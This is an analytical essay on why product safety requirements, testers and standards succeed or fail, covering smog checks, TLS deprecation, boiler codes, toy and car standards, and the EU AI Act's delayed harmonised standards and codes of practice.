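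Carmakers sometimes cheat by agreement rather than because of competition. Several German carmakers, including Volkswagen, coordinated to limit how much of the neutralising fluid their diesel cars carried. Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2023) estimate that carmakers' collusion over emissions cost society between €0.73 billion and €2.51 billion through extra pollution. A firm that breaks a rule along with its rivals is harder to spot than one that breaks it alone, and it shares the blame. Barahona and colleagues use the same argument to explain why inspectors struggle in Chilean towns where every station is lenient.

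### The case for keeping several testers

Competition between testers can make inspections faster. In Chile, they took about 25 minutes before a competitor arrived and 26% less time afterwards. Some of the time saved may have come from skipping checks, but even if none of it did, Barahona and colleagues estimate that returning to one firm would cost each driver only about $3 in time. Competition did not measurably improve the stations' cleanliness, signs or access. Prices need not rise with one firm either, because firms would still compete for the concession. In Chile's past tenders, larger contracts attracted more bidders and lower bids.

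This is a reasonable answer for smog checks, which are cheap, standardised and easy to put out to tender. It suits medical devices less well, because testing a pacemaker takes different expertise from testing an artificial hip, and delays can keep useful products from patients. Europe's shortage suggests the risk of having too few testers, but requirements also became stricter at the same time, so we can't separate the effect of the number of testers.

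A single tester has no competitors pushing it to be lenient, but it can still fail in other ways. Its staff may take bribes or grow too close to the firms they inspect, and drivers have nowhere else to go if it treats them badly. The FDA has no competitor in approving American medical devices, yet the 510(k) rules led it to clear the ASR hips.

Payment by the tested firm also has defenders. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, argue on theoretical grounds that certification gives buyers more information when sellers request it than when buyers do. If good firms routinely get certificates, buyers have reason to suspect a product without one. This is a good argument for letting sellers request tests but not for letting them choose the tester, and it fails if bad firms can get certificates as easily as good ones.

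The Gujarat arrangement avoids much of this dispute because several auditors stay in business but firms cannot choose between them. This preserves capacity and gives the regulator an alternative if one auditor is slow or dishonest. Barahona and colleagues suggest something similar for large Chilean cities. The government would assign each driver to a station, and drivers who wanted a different one could trade places or pay a tax to switch.

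Random assignment is harder when only a handful of testers understand a product, and a firm may reasonably object to showing its designs to a tester that also works for its competitors. A permanent scheme would also need a levy or a public budget, because the trial paid its auditors from money raised for the study. Gujarat's regulator was changing its rules after the trial to make audits independent, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. If factories there paid a levy, they would have an incentive to keep it low, and auditors paid too little to take the samples would again be tempted to invent the results.

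## What kept some safety requirements in force

Gujarat's pollution limits did not change during the auditing trial, but factories polluted less once honest reports reached a regulator that could cut off their electricity. Requirements that lasted in other fields often had similar support from outside the text, such as a gatekeeper that refused products that didn't meet them or an insurer that paid when products failed. It is hard to prove that this support kept the requirements in force, because some of them were also cheap to meet or popular with customers.

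### Browsers that refuse old encryption

On the web, TLS took over much of the work that IPsec's designers had in mind. TLS 1.0, which dates from 1999, and TLS 1.1 both depend on weak cryptography. Version 1.2 fixed the main problems in 2008, but website owners had little reason to upgrade because visitors noticed no difference. If a server supported only an old version, browsers silently fell back to it, as *On the Feasibility of Fine-Grained TLS Security Configurations in Web Browsers* (2018) explained.

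In October 2018 the makers of Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge announced that their browsers would stop accepting TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in March 2020. A site that had not upgraded by then would fail to load. The old versions already carried little traffic:

- Chrome: 0.5% of encrypted web connections, according to Benjamin (2018), in *Intent to Deprecate*.
- Safari: about 0.4%, since Apple told SecurityWeek that 99.6% used TLS 1.2.
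- Edge: less than 1%, according to Microsoft.
- Firefox: 0.65 to 1% for TLS 1.0, falling to between 0.46 and 0.68% by September 2019.

The Firefox figures come from Thomson (2019), in *Intent to unship*. Thomson wrote that this usage was much higher than Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, would ordinarily tolerate when removing a feature, but that Mozilla was confident the other browser makers would keep their commitment. If Firefox alone had refused the old versions, some sites would have opened only in Chrome, and some Firefox users would have switched. The joint date removed that risk, and it left websites with almost no way to reach their visitors without supporting newer versions.

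Shortly before the deadline for removing TLS 1.0 and 1.1 from browsers, Netcraft's *Browsers on track to block 850,000 TLS 1.0 sites* reported how many sites were about to become unreachable. Then the pandemic began, and Google, Microsoft and Mozilla postponed the change, according to SecurityWeek's *Browser Makers Delay Removal of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 Support*. A notice quoted in Tsai's *Chrome and Firefox Postpone Disabling TLS 1.0 and 1.1* explains that Mozilla even switched the old versions back on so that people could reach government sites with COVID-19 information. Sophos' *Firefox 78 is out with a mysteriously empty list of security fixes* reports that Firefox dropped those versions later the same year. The airbag requirement took more than a decade to recover from its postponements, but the reason for this delay was temporary, and the browser makers needed only a software update to drop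 the old versions.

For *Top 1 Million Analysis*, Helme (2026) tested the million most popular sites in June 2026 and got responses from 819,002. Only 106 still connected over TLS 1.0, down from 512 in 2022, and none over TLS 1.1.

Nobody had to inspect the servers. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) points out that an attack on an old version of TLS works only if both ends of the connection accept that version, so a server that still offers TLS 1.0 alongside newer versions poses little extra risk to someone with an up-to-date browser. Many servers kept offering the old versions. The SANS Internet Storm Center found in 2021 that their share had barely changed in six months, but thought this was hardly a serious problem.

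The browsers' refusal probably explains only the last part of the change. When the browser makers announced the date, more than 99% of connections in most browsers already used newer versions, and the payment-card industry's security rules had stopped accepting TLS 1.0. Upgrading was also easy. Adam Langley of the Chrome team noted in the discussion of Benjamin's announcement that TLS versions depend on the server's software and that few such programs exist, so an owner can often upgrade by installing an update. A requirement to redesign a product would meet more resistance.

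Refusal also causes problems for people with old equipment. In the discussion after Thomson's message, one user described taking a Windows XP computer out of storage to manage an old network switch because newer browsers could no longer open the switch's settings page.

A similar gate now enforces a limit that tightens on a schedule. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and industry rules limit how long a certificate can last, because a stolen or mistaken one is dangerous until it expires. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in 2027 and 47 in 2029. Three months after the first cut, Helme found that 199 days had become the most common lifetime for certificates from DigiCert, a large commercial issuer. But 77% of all certificates lasted 90 days, because the big free issuers had already chosen that period. Most websites therefore don't have to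 shorten their certificates yet, but they will by 2029.

### Boilers and the insurer's inspector

Congress passed steamboat safety laws in 1838, 1852 and 1871. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law-review note, counts all three among the regulations that failed to prevent the harm they addressed. It argues that safety rules succeed only with technical expertise, central oversight and a way to adapt to new technology.

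Factory boilers eventually had all three. In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts and then Ohio wrote boiler rules, and manufacturers faced having to meet different rules in every state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers offered a single code, which it completed in 1914 and published in 1915. States and cities wrote it into their laws, and the society's committee kept revising it. Manufacturers had a commercial reason to support the code because one design could then be legal in many states.

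Many of the inspectors worked for insurance companies, which gave them a different incentive from that of Chile's smog-check stations. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 boilers, and an explosion costs it $50,000. If lenient inspections raise the yearly chance of an explosion from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000, the insurer expects to pay for two more explosions a year, or $100,000. A smog-check station that passes a dirty car pays nothing for the pollution. (The insurance figures are invented.)

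Insurers also compete for customers, and one could insure a bad boiler at a higher premium. State law limited this by requiring an inspection whatever the insurer thought of the risk. Insurers also have no financial reason to prevent harm that their policies don't cover.

Boiler explosions became much rarer over the twentieth century, but the code was only one of several possible causes. Steel improved, welded seams replaced riveted ones, and automatic controls replaced attendants. Many factories also scrapped their boilers and bought electricity instead.

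### A toy standard that updates by default

The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 made the toy standard of the standards body ASTM, known as F963, mandatory from February 2009. It also set a procedure for later editions, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024) describes:

1. ASTM revises the standard and notifies the Commission.
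2. The Commission has 90 days to tell ASTM that the revision does not improve the safety of toys.
3. If it doesn't object, the new edition becomes law 180 days after ASTM's notice.

Under the toy law, a new edition of the standard takes effect unless the Commission objects, so a better edition can become law even if the Commission does nothing. But a better seat-back standard from SAE would change nothing in law until NHTSA completed a rulemaking. The Commission can also block an edition of the toy standard that lowers protection. This lets the agency stop a private committee from weakening a rule, while the airbag ruling made an agency explain why it was repealing one.

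The Commission used its power to object in 2017. Push and pull toys had been limited to 85 decibels in the noise test, but that year's edition contained a clause, added without a ballot, that in effect exempted them. The Commission adopted the edition without that clause, so the limit stayed in force.

The 2023 edition gave these toys a limit of their own, 94 decibels. The Commission accepted it on the grounds that a walking child's ear is further from the toy than the old limit assumed. Its calculation starts from 92.3 decibels at the ear, which it considers acceptable for an hour and a half of play. The ear is about 63.5 centimetres from the toy and the test microphone is 50 centimetres away, so the microphone may record

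92.3 + 20 × log₁₀(63.5 / 50) = 94.4 decibels,

which rounds to 94. The Commission concluded that this kept the previous level of safety. The old limit had allowed only 90 decibels at the ear, however, and the extra 2.3 decibels represent about 70% more sound energy. The reasoning about distance is sound, but the new limit is somewhat looser than the Commission's conclusion suggests.

Other changes in 2023 closed loopholes. The 2016 edition had introduced tests for materials that swell in water and can block a child's intestine, but only for pieces small enough to swallow when sold. Companies then sold swelling pieces inside larger shells that a child could break or dissolve, and pieces that were already swollen but could shrink and swell again. The new edition covers both. It also extends rough-handling tests to toys for children over eight that contain small batteries.

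The toy standard is still only as strict as ASTM's committee makes it. The law doesn't require ASTM to revise it, and six years passed between the 2017 and 2023 editions. If Congress had given car seats the same procedure, the seat-back limit would be no higher today, because SAE hasn't raised its own figure either. A weak edition also becomes law by default if the Commission misses the problem or lacks the staff to examine the edition within 90 days.

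The Commission can fill gaps with its own rules. According to NIST (2025), it published one on water beads in December 2025. Another covers neck floats for babies. NIST's *Mandatory Toy Safety Standards* notes that F963 sets no specific performance requirements for these floats.

Safety requirements may be easier to keep in force for toys than for many other products. Dangerous toys alarm parents, large retailers have reputations to protect, and consumer groups read the revisions. Two of these groups, the Consumer Federation of America and Kids in Danger, wrote in support of the 2023 edition. A standard for a less familiar product might get no such attention during the 90 days.

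### Lawsuits against products that comply

A carmaker that meets a federal standard can still lose a lawsuit under common law, the law that judges develop through individual cases. This gives carmakers a reason to exceed limits that regulators have let become outdated.

Two Supreme Court cases set the boundary of this liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Alexis Geier was seriously injured when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. The car had seat belts but no airbag, and she argued that Honda should have installed one. The federal rule for that model year let carmakers choose among several kinds of automatic protection and introduce them gradually. The Court blocked the lawsuit by five votes to four. It held that the Department of Transportation had deliberately sought a mix of devices, partly to win public acceptance, and that a legal duty to install airbags would have defeated that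 plan.

*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) concerned Thanh Williamson, who died in a crash while wearing a lap belt in an inner rear seat of a 1993 Mazda minivan. The standard allowed either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt there, and Mazda argued that this choice protected it as Honda's had. All eight justices who took part allowed the lawsuit to continue. The department had left the choice open mainly because it doubted that shoulder belts in those seats would be worth their cost, not because it wanted carmakers to use different belts. Nearly every federal standard involves a judgement about cost, so if that were enough to block lawsuits, most federal minimum standards would also become maximum standards.

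A carmaker that meets a standard is therefore protected from such lawsuits only if the regulator meant to preserve the carmaker's choice of design. The seat-back limit seems to be like the rule in Williamson, since it sets a minimum strength and no policy depends on some seats being weak. But a regulator that wanted to stop these lawsuits could write a rule that aims, in part, to give carmakers a choice of designs.

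Liability is probably one reason modern seats are so much stronger than the law requires, but it can't be the only one, since seats were already that strong before the Safety Act. Its effect is also hard to measure, because after a settlement the public rarely learns what the carmaker paid or changed. Another weakness of lawsuits as protection is that they begin only after someone is hurt.

### Crash-test stars

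Since 1979 NHTSA has published crash-test results for new cars under its New Car Assessment Program, now known for its five-star ratings. The ratings are separate from the mandatory standards, so a carmaker can legally sell a car with a poor score. They address the problem of the hidden fire barrier because buyers can compare ratings without knowing anything about the parts that affect them.

Carmakers responded to the early tests by improving how cars protected belted occupants. NHTSA later compared deaths in real crashes and found that these changes saved lives in passenger cars. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) therefore includes them in the agency's count, although no law required them. NHTSA's evaluations found no such effect in light trucks. A good score does not by itself show that fewer people die, and the same tests may have led to more useful changes in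 one kind of vehicle than in another. Carmakers were also competing on safety for other reasons, such as strong demand for airbags in the early 1990s.

Ratings go out of date too, because a test that nearly every car passes no longer rewards improvement. In November 2024 NHTSA completed an update that added four technologies to its ratings from the 2026 model year, including automatic braking for pedestrians and systems that keep a car in its lane. In September 2025 it postponed the change by a year at the carmakers' request. Shepardson reports in *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* that the carmakers' association had complained that the agency hadn't published its pedestrian test procedures. The complaint was fair, since engineers can't design for an unpublished test. The association also warned that very few vehicles would qualify for the top ratings on the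 original schedule.

No carmaker had to meet the new criteria, so the request to postpone them is good evidence that star ratings affect sales. It also suggests that even voluntary measures face pressure for delay once they start to matter commercially.

### How many lives the car standards saved

The broadest evidence that many early requirements lasted is NHTSA's estimate of the lives saved by vehicle safety technology. The agency has evaluated individual technologies since 1975 by comparing deaths in vehicles built just before and just after carmakers introduced each one. It then combines the results. Kahane illustrates the method with 1,000 drivers killed in frontal crashes in cars with 1960 technology:

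| Technology added | Reduction in deaths | Deaths remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,000 |
| Steering column that absorbs energy | 12.1% | 879 |
| Lap-and-shoulder belt, if worn | 42% | 510 |
| Airbag | 25.3% | 381 |

NHTSA works backwards through these steps. For every 381 belted drivers who died in such crashes in cars with all three technologies, it infers that 1,000 would have died without them, so the technologies saved 619.

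*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved more than 860,000 lives from 1968 to 2019. It attributes 64% of these, or 552,174, to the federal standards and the other 36% to equipment that carmakers adopted voluntarily before NHTSA proposed to require it. NHTSA's press release for the research, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, attributes all 860,000 to the standards.

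To divide the credit, Simons and colleagues looked at the last model year before the agency proposed each rule. If 30% of new cars already had the technology, they treated 30% as voluntary in every later year and, once all new cars had it, credited the standard with the other 70%. But voluntary adoption would often have kept growing, as it probably would have for airbags. If a technology would eventually have reached 60% of new cars without a rule, the standard deserves credit for only 40%.

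Simons and colleagues may also have erred in the opposite direction by assuming that the early voluntary equipment worked as well as equipment that met the final standard. Where it didn't, the standard deserves some of the credit they gave to carmakers.

The standards' share of lives saved rose from about 18% in 1968 to a majority by 1986 and roughly 69% in the past two decades. One reason is that NHTSA began issuing rules before most cars had the technology. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) notes that the agency's evaluations also included some technologies, such as antilock brakes, that turned out not to reduce deaths.

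Falling costs probably helped the early requirements last, since a firm has less reason to fight a requirement as it becomes cheaper to meet. Simons and colleagues estimate that the safety equipment in an average car cost $607 in the 1976 model year and $552 in 1985, in 2019 dollars, as manufacturers learned to make the same parts more cheaply. New requirements had raised the total to $2,428 by 2019, but the estimated benefits that year were 23 times the costs.

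The lives-saved figures measure the effect of equipment on the road, so they can't show which clauses still constrained carmakers. Few carmakers would remove seat belts if the law stopped requiring them. Vehicle technology also accounts for only part of the improvement in road safety. Deaths of car and light-truck occupants per mile fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Kahane attributes a 56% reduction in risk to vehicle technology and a 57% reduction to everything else, including better roads, better medicine and fewer young drivers. Together, these reductions leave about 19% of the original risk (0.44 × 0.43), which is an 81% reduction.

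Even the vehicles' share depended on state laws as well as the federal rules. Kahane found only one abrupt fall in vehicle risk, between 1984 and 1988, when those laws prompted millions of people to start wearing seat belts that had been in their cars for years.

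## AI standards and the European deadlines

Standards bodies have so far finished AI standards that mostly describe how a company must run itself, while most of the car standards behind NHTSA's estimate of lives saved describe what a vehicle must do in a test. The European Union has asked for more demanding AI standards, but its lawmakers have already postponed the rules that were supposed to rely on them.

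### Standards for running an AI company

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. Managers must adopt an AI policy, and staff must assess each system's risks and effects on people, choose controls, keep records, run internal audits and correct the problems they find. A company must meet these requirements to be certified, but it decides which risks are acceptable, and it may leave out any of the 38 controls listed in an annex if it records its reasons.

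Suppose a company's software ranks job applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of qualified men and 8% of qualified women. An auditor can check that the company looked for such a gap, decided what to do about it and documented the decision. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum gap, so a company that accepts this one and documents its reasons can keep its certificate.

ISO/IEC 42001's companion standards on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894) and impact assessment (ISO/IEC 42005) contain only recommendations. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the firms that audit companies against 42001, but the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the trial.

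The European Commission considered whether the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 could support the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The law bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for a "high-risk" group. The Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples of high-risk uses, including software that scores exams, sorts CVs or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the standard was unsuitable because it defines "risk" differently. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk is the effect of uncertainty, which a company can measure against its own objectives. In the AI Act, it is the probability and severity of harm. A lawsuit that would cost the company money and a biased exam score that would keep a student out of university could therefore rank very differently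 under the two definitions.

CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's recognised standards bodies, published their own quality management standard in October 2026. It supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a provider (the company that puts an AI system on the market) to have written procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Article 17 sets no minimum accuracy or maximum failure rate, and there is little reason for a standard based on it to set them.

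Rules about procedures suit software that changes every month, because a duty to test before each release continues to apply, while a test result applies only to the version tested. But an auditor may approve the procedures without examining the product, as the certifier of PIP's breast implants did.

### The clauses still in draft

The remaining European standards should come closer to the AI system itself. The AI Act already sets the requirements, and the standards are meant to turn them into something a company can test:

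| Subject | What the AI Act requires | Kind of clause |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find foreseeable risks and reduce them until the remainder is "acceptable" | Process, with no figure |
| Training data | Relevant and sufficiently representative | Performance, with no figure |
| Logging | The system records events automatically | Prescriptive |
| Human oversight | A person can override the system or halt it, with a "stop" button or something similar | Mostly prescriptive |
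| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | An "appropriate" level | Performance, with no figure |

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that this missing figure is the main gap in AI regulation, in Europe and elsewhere. In aviation, by contrast, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set an acceptable probability of failure for AI systems and the range of conditions it applies to. A statistical test would then estimate whether a system stays below that limit, without access to its inner workings.

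To show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. Many AI systems could run that many in a day, whereas a plant may need years to collect equivalent evidence about its industrial valves. But the result holds only if the test cases resemble real use. Levy and Perl cite work in which small changes to the wording of a harmful request changed, in 5 to 20% of cases, whether leading language models complied. Their own method excludes deliberate attacks, so it suits automatic braking better than a chatbot that people are trying to trick.

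A clause without a number cannot go out of date the way the seat-back limit did, but two companies can set very different limits under it and both claim an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is the main American document. It organises the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and companies can follow as much of it as they like. Levy and Perl count 13 risks and over 400 suggested actions in its supplement on generative AI, but those figures come from the April 2024 draft. The final version, published three months later, had 12 risks and just over 200 actions. The shorter list may be better, and the cut changed nobody's obligations because every action was voluntary.

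Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the federal government. A new administration revoked the order in January 2025. Levy and Perl found that Congress had still passed no binding AI law by early 2026.

NIST set up the AI Safety Institute after the order. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing and research. It has since evaluated Chinese models, and in February 2026 it started an initiative on standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The department gave CAISI no power to keep a model off the market, and American companies submitted their models under voluntary agreements. Because companies could decline the tests, CAISI's work is closer to the crash-test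 ratings than to the federal car standards. Unlike NHTSA, however, CAISI does not routinely buy products and publish scores that customers can compare.

### How the high-risk rules moved

The EU planned to have the standards ready before the high-risk rules applied. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives most of the dates:

- June 2021: CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write AI standards.
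- May 2023: The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI, due in April 2025.
- August 2024: The AI Act enters into force. Its rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment are to apply from August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027.
- February 2025: About a dozen officials review all the drafts. They find problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fit together.
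- April 2025: The standards bodies miss the deadline. In June the Commission sets a new one, August 2025, and they miss that too.
- November 2025: The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk rules.
- July 2026: Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves the dates to December 2027 for high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI inside products.

The Council approved the regulation in late June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. That was six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied, on 2 August. A company that had prepared for that date learned only in the last weeks that it had another 16 months.

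The original timetable was never realistic. The Commission allowed 23 months for the standards, but European standards usually take six years. At that pace they would arrive in May 2029, after both of the new dates. JTC 21 had a two-year head start, but it began before lawmakers had settled the text of the Act.

### Was the delay justified?

Lawmakers gave missing standards as one reason for the postponement. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the reasoning attached to the regulation, also cites the slow creation of national authorities and the cost of complying without guidance. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the aim as giving companies access to the standards and guidelines they need before the requirements apply, and the law firm Pinsent Masons gives a similar account.

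A company can legally comply with the AI Act without a harmonised standard, but it would have to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means and then defend that choice to an authority that might not exist yet. Under the 2024 Act, the maker of certain biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, can assess its own product only if it applies harmonised standards in full. Without them, it must use a notified body, an outside organisation authorised to do the assessment. This could create backlogs like those in Europe when many medical devices needed assessment by a few newly authorised bodies at once. There was therefore a reasonable case for some delay to the deadlines.

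The objection to the delay is that it rewarded lateness. Many of the experts on JTC 21 work for companies that the high-risk rules will cover. Suppose compliance costs one of these companies €3 million a year. Sixteen more months without the rules saves it €4 million, while a competitor that prepared on time has already spent its money. Nobody has shown that members of JTC 21 slowed the work deliberately, and the Commission's review of the drafts suggests that the work was hard. But companies can benefit from a committee's slowness without causing it, and members of the next committee have now seen that missing a deadline can get the rules postponed.

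The Commission's first proposal would have made this incentive worse. It tied the start of the rules to a decision that standards and other support were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as final limits, so the faster the committee worked, the sooner its members would have had to comply. Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates, a clear improvement. They also called on the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time, but set no consequence for failure. The EU moved its medical-device deadlines repeatedly after similar shortages, so a second postponement is quite possible.

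Some critics of the law also dislike the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly gave Brussels more time without fixing this. If that is right, companies will ask for another delay in 2027.

### A code instead of a standard for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, come under a separate chapter of the AI Act that has applied since August 2025. As of October 2026, no harmonised standard covered them because the Commission had not requested one. The Commission instead points companies to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A standards committee could not have produced a standard in time, and the Act lets companies rely on a code until a harmonised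 standard exists.

The difference matters if a regulator challenges a company, because a code, unlike a harmonised standard, gives no presumption of conformity. Lawmakers confirmed this in the Omnibus, writing that codes of practice have "limited legal effect". A company can cite the code as evidence that it complied, but the Commission can find a violation without first rebutting a presumption in the company's favour.

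This leaves companies with less legal certainty, but it may protect the public better while the science is young. A weak harmonised standard could shield every company that met it, much as Kentucky's presumption shields the makers of old designs, whereas a weak code gives companies less protection. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power under the original Act to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The code is therefore likely to remain voluntary, though a company that refuses to sign has to show some other way of complying.

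Many of the code's clauses concern how companies are organised. Commitment 8, for example, requires a company with the most capable models to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and describe the arrangement in its own safety framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a legal study of what this commitment means, and it ends with a checklist. If companies need a checklist to interpret the commitment, some will interpret it loosely, in their own favour.

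Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there were and what the companies changed afterwards. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which three campaign and research groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, as independent engineers checked the auditors' readings in Gujarat.

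### Who sits on the drafting committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 in a report that Euronews (2025) covered. Companies and consultancies accounted for 55% of them and civil society for 9%. The European Commission (2025) replied that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts. It agreed that industry had the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards.

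A year later, in February 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman that, according to a JTC 21 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This may not contradict the earlier claim, since membership could have changed and the questionnaire covers only those who answered it. An "independent" may also be a consultant with industry clients. Outsiders can't check, because the committee's online platform lists the national standards body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

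The number of experts a group has is also only a rough guide to its influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group drafting the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, a consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year for its work on all standards, from toys to AI, so those experts are probably stretched thin. National standards bodies, not individual experts, cast the final votes.

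Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the process was too closed. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, and to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. The Commission objected that those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI. It also argued that a draft has no legal effect, so there is no overriding public interest in seeing the documents used to prepare it. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in May 2026 that the EU's top court had left that question open when it ruled that the public must have access to finished harmonised standards.

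Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration, because the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before approving it, but that she still suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) presents this as a request to the Commission, which cannot simply order private bodies to publish their minutes.

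If JTC 21's papers were public, people could see who asks for a weaker clause, as they could on the IETF's public mailing list for IPsec. At present, if a company's expert persuades the committee to change a "shall" to a "should", the public may see the new wording in the draft released for comment, but not who proposed it or what they said.

### Common specifications

If a committee is late or produces a poor standard, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", technical requirements that it issues itself and that give the same presumption of conformity. The European Ombudsman asked whether the Commission would use them to replace deficient AI standards. In its February reply, the Commission said it had no such plan at that stage, though it might issue guidance to fill gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

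The Commission urged the committee to hurry and then proposed postponing the law, rather than using common specifications. This was a mistake, at least in the signal it sent. Common specifications are the best answer to the objection that committees benefit from being late, because a committee that missed its deadline would lose control of the text. The Commission had some reason to hesitate, since writing technical requirements takes expertise found largely in industry, and companies may resist a text they had little part in drafting. But it says it has enough in-house expertise to judge the committee's standards, so it could at least have prepared a short specification for the simpler subjects, such as logging.

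The Commission's proposal of October 2026 would replace the EU's current standardisation law, according to Adach. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), it would clarify when the Commission can fall back on common specifications, allow wider use of outside technical specifications and let other standards organisations contribute. Companies could use interim results to support their claims of conformity. That would help a company facing a deadline without a finished standard, but an interim text may not have passed a public consultation or a final vote, so it could contain errors or concessions that nobody outside the committee has challenged.

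In their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (December 2026), Small Business Standards and two other business groups welcome the proposal's aims and ask for stronger representation of small firms. The proposal is not yet law, so it will probably come too late to speed up the first AI standards. Even if they had taken the proposed average of four years, standards requested in May 2023 would have been due in May 2027, only seven months before the high-risk rules apply.

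### Which failures are visible so far

The clearest change is the postponement of the high-risk rules, which happened before any company had to meet them. The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. The 2024 Act required companies to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. Companies now have to take measures to support its development, so one whose staff learn nothing from a training course may still comply.

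The delay also enlarges an exemption for older products. If a company sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could still be on sale in 2037 without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. This condition should limit the problem because companies update software often. But it also gives them a reason to postpone significant improvements or describe them as minor, and how much the exemption matters will depend on what counts as "significant".

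The Omnibus has also narrowed the category of safety components, which can make AI in a regulated product high-risk. The provider's stated purpose now determines whether the AI has a safety function, and features meant only for convenience or performance optimisation don't count. This sensibly excludes the AI in a coffee machine that learns its owner's habits, but it could also tempt a manufacturer to label a feature that affects safety as "performance optimisation", much as Chrysler designed a small car to count as a light truck.

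For AI in factory machines, lawmakers moved most of the requirements from the AI Act to the EU's machinery law. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into that law, to apply by August 2028. They could work as the replacement in NFPA 79 did, but nobody can judge them until they are written. The regulation that made this change also strengthened the AI Act by banning systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

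Other failures can't be observed yet. Notified bodies have not had to compete for AI customers under the high-risk rules, so there are no pass rates to compare. In any case, for most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, providers will assess their own systems. The standards currently contain no limits, so none can be outgrown. It won't be clear until 2028 at the earliest whether authorities will enforce the high-risk rules.

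Outsiders could start checking now for weaker wording. CEN and CENELEC put each draft out for public comment before the final vote, so a consumer group could compare the draft and final versions of every standard and list each "shall" that became a "should". It would need both texts, which the standards bodies normally sell. The EU court's ruling on public access should make the final versions easier to get once the Commission has cited them.

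## AI companies' own safety frameworks

The leading AI companies publish safety policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, that specify which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. Unlike the formal AI standards, these policies have already been through three years of intense competition. They are also free to read, whereas standards bodies sell their texts, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps its old versions online with most of the changes marked.

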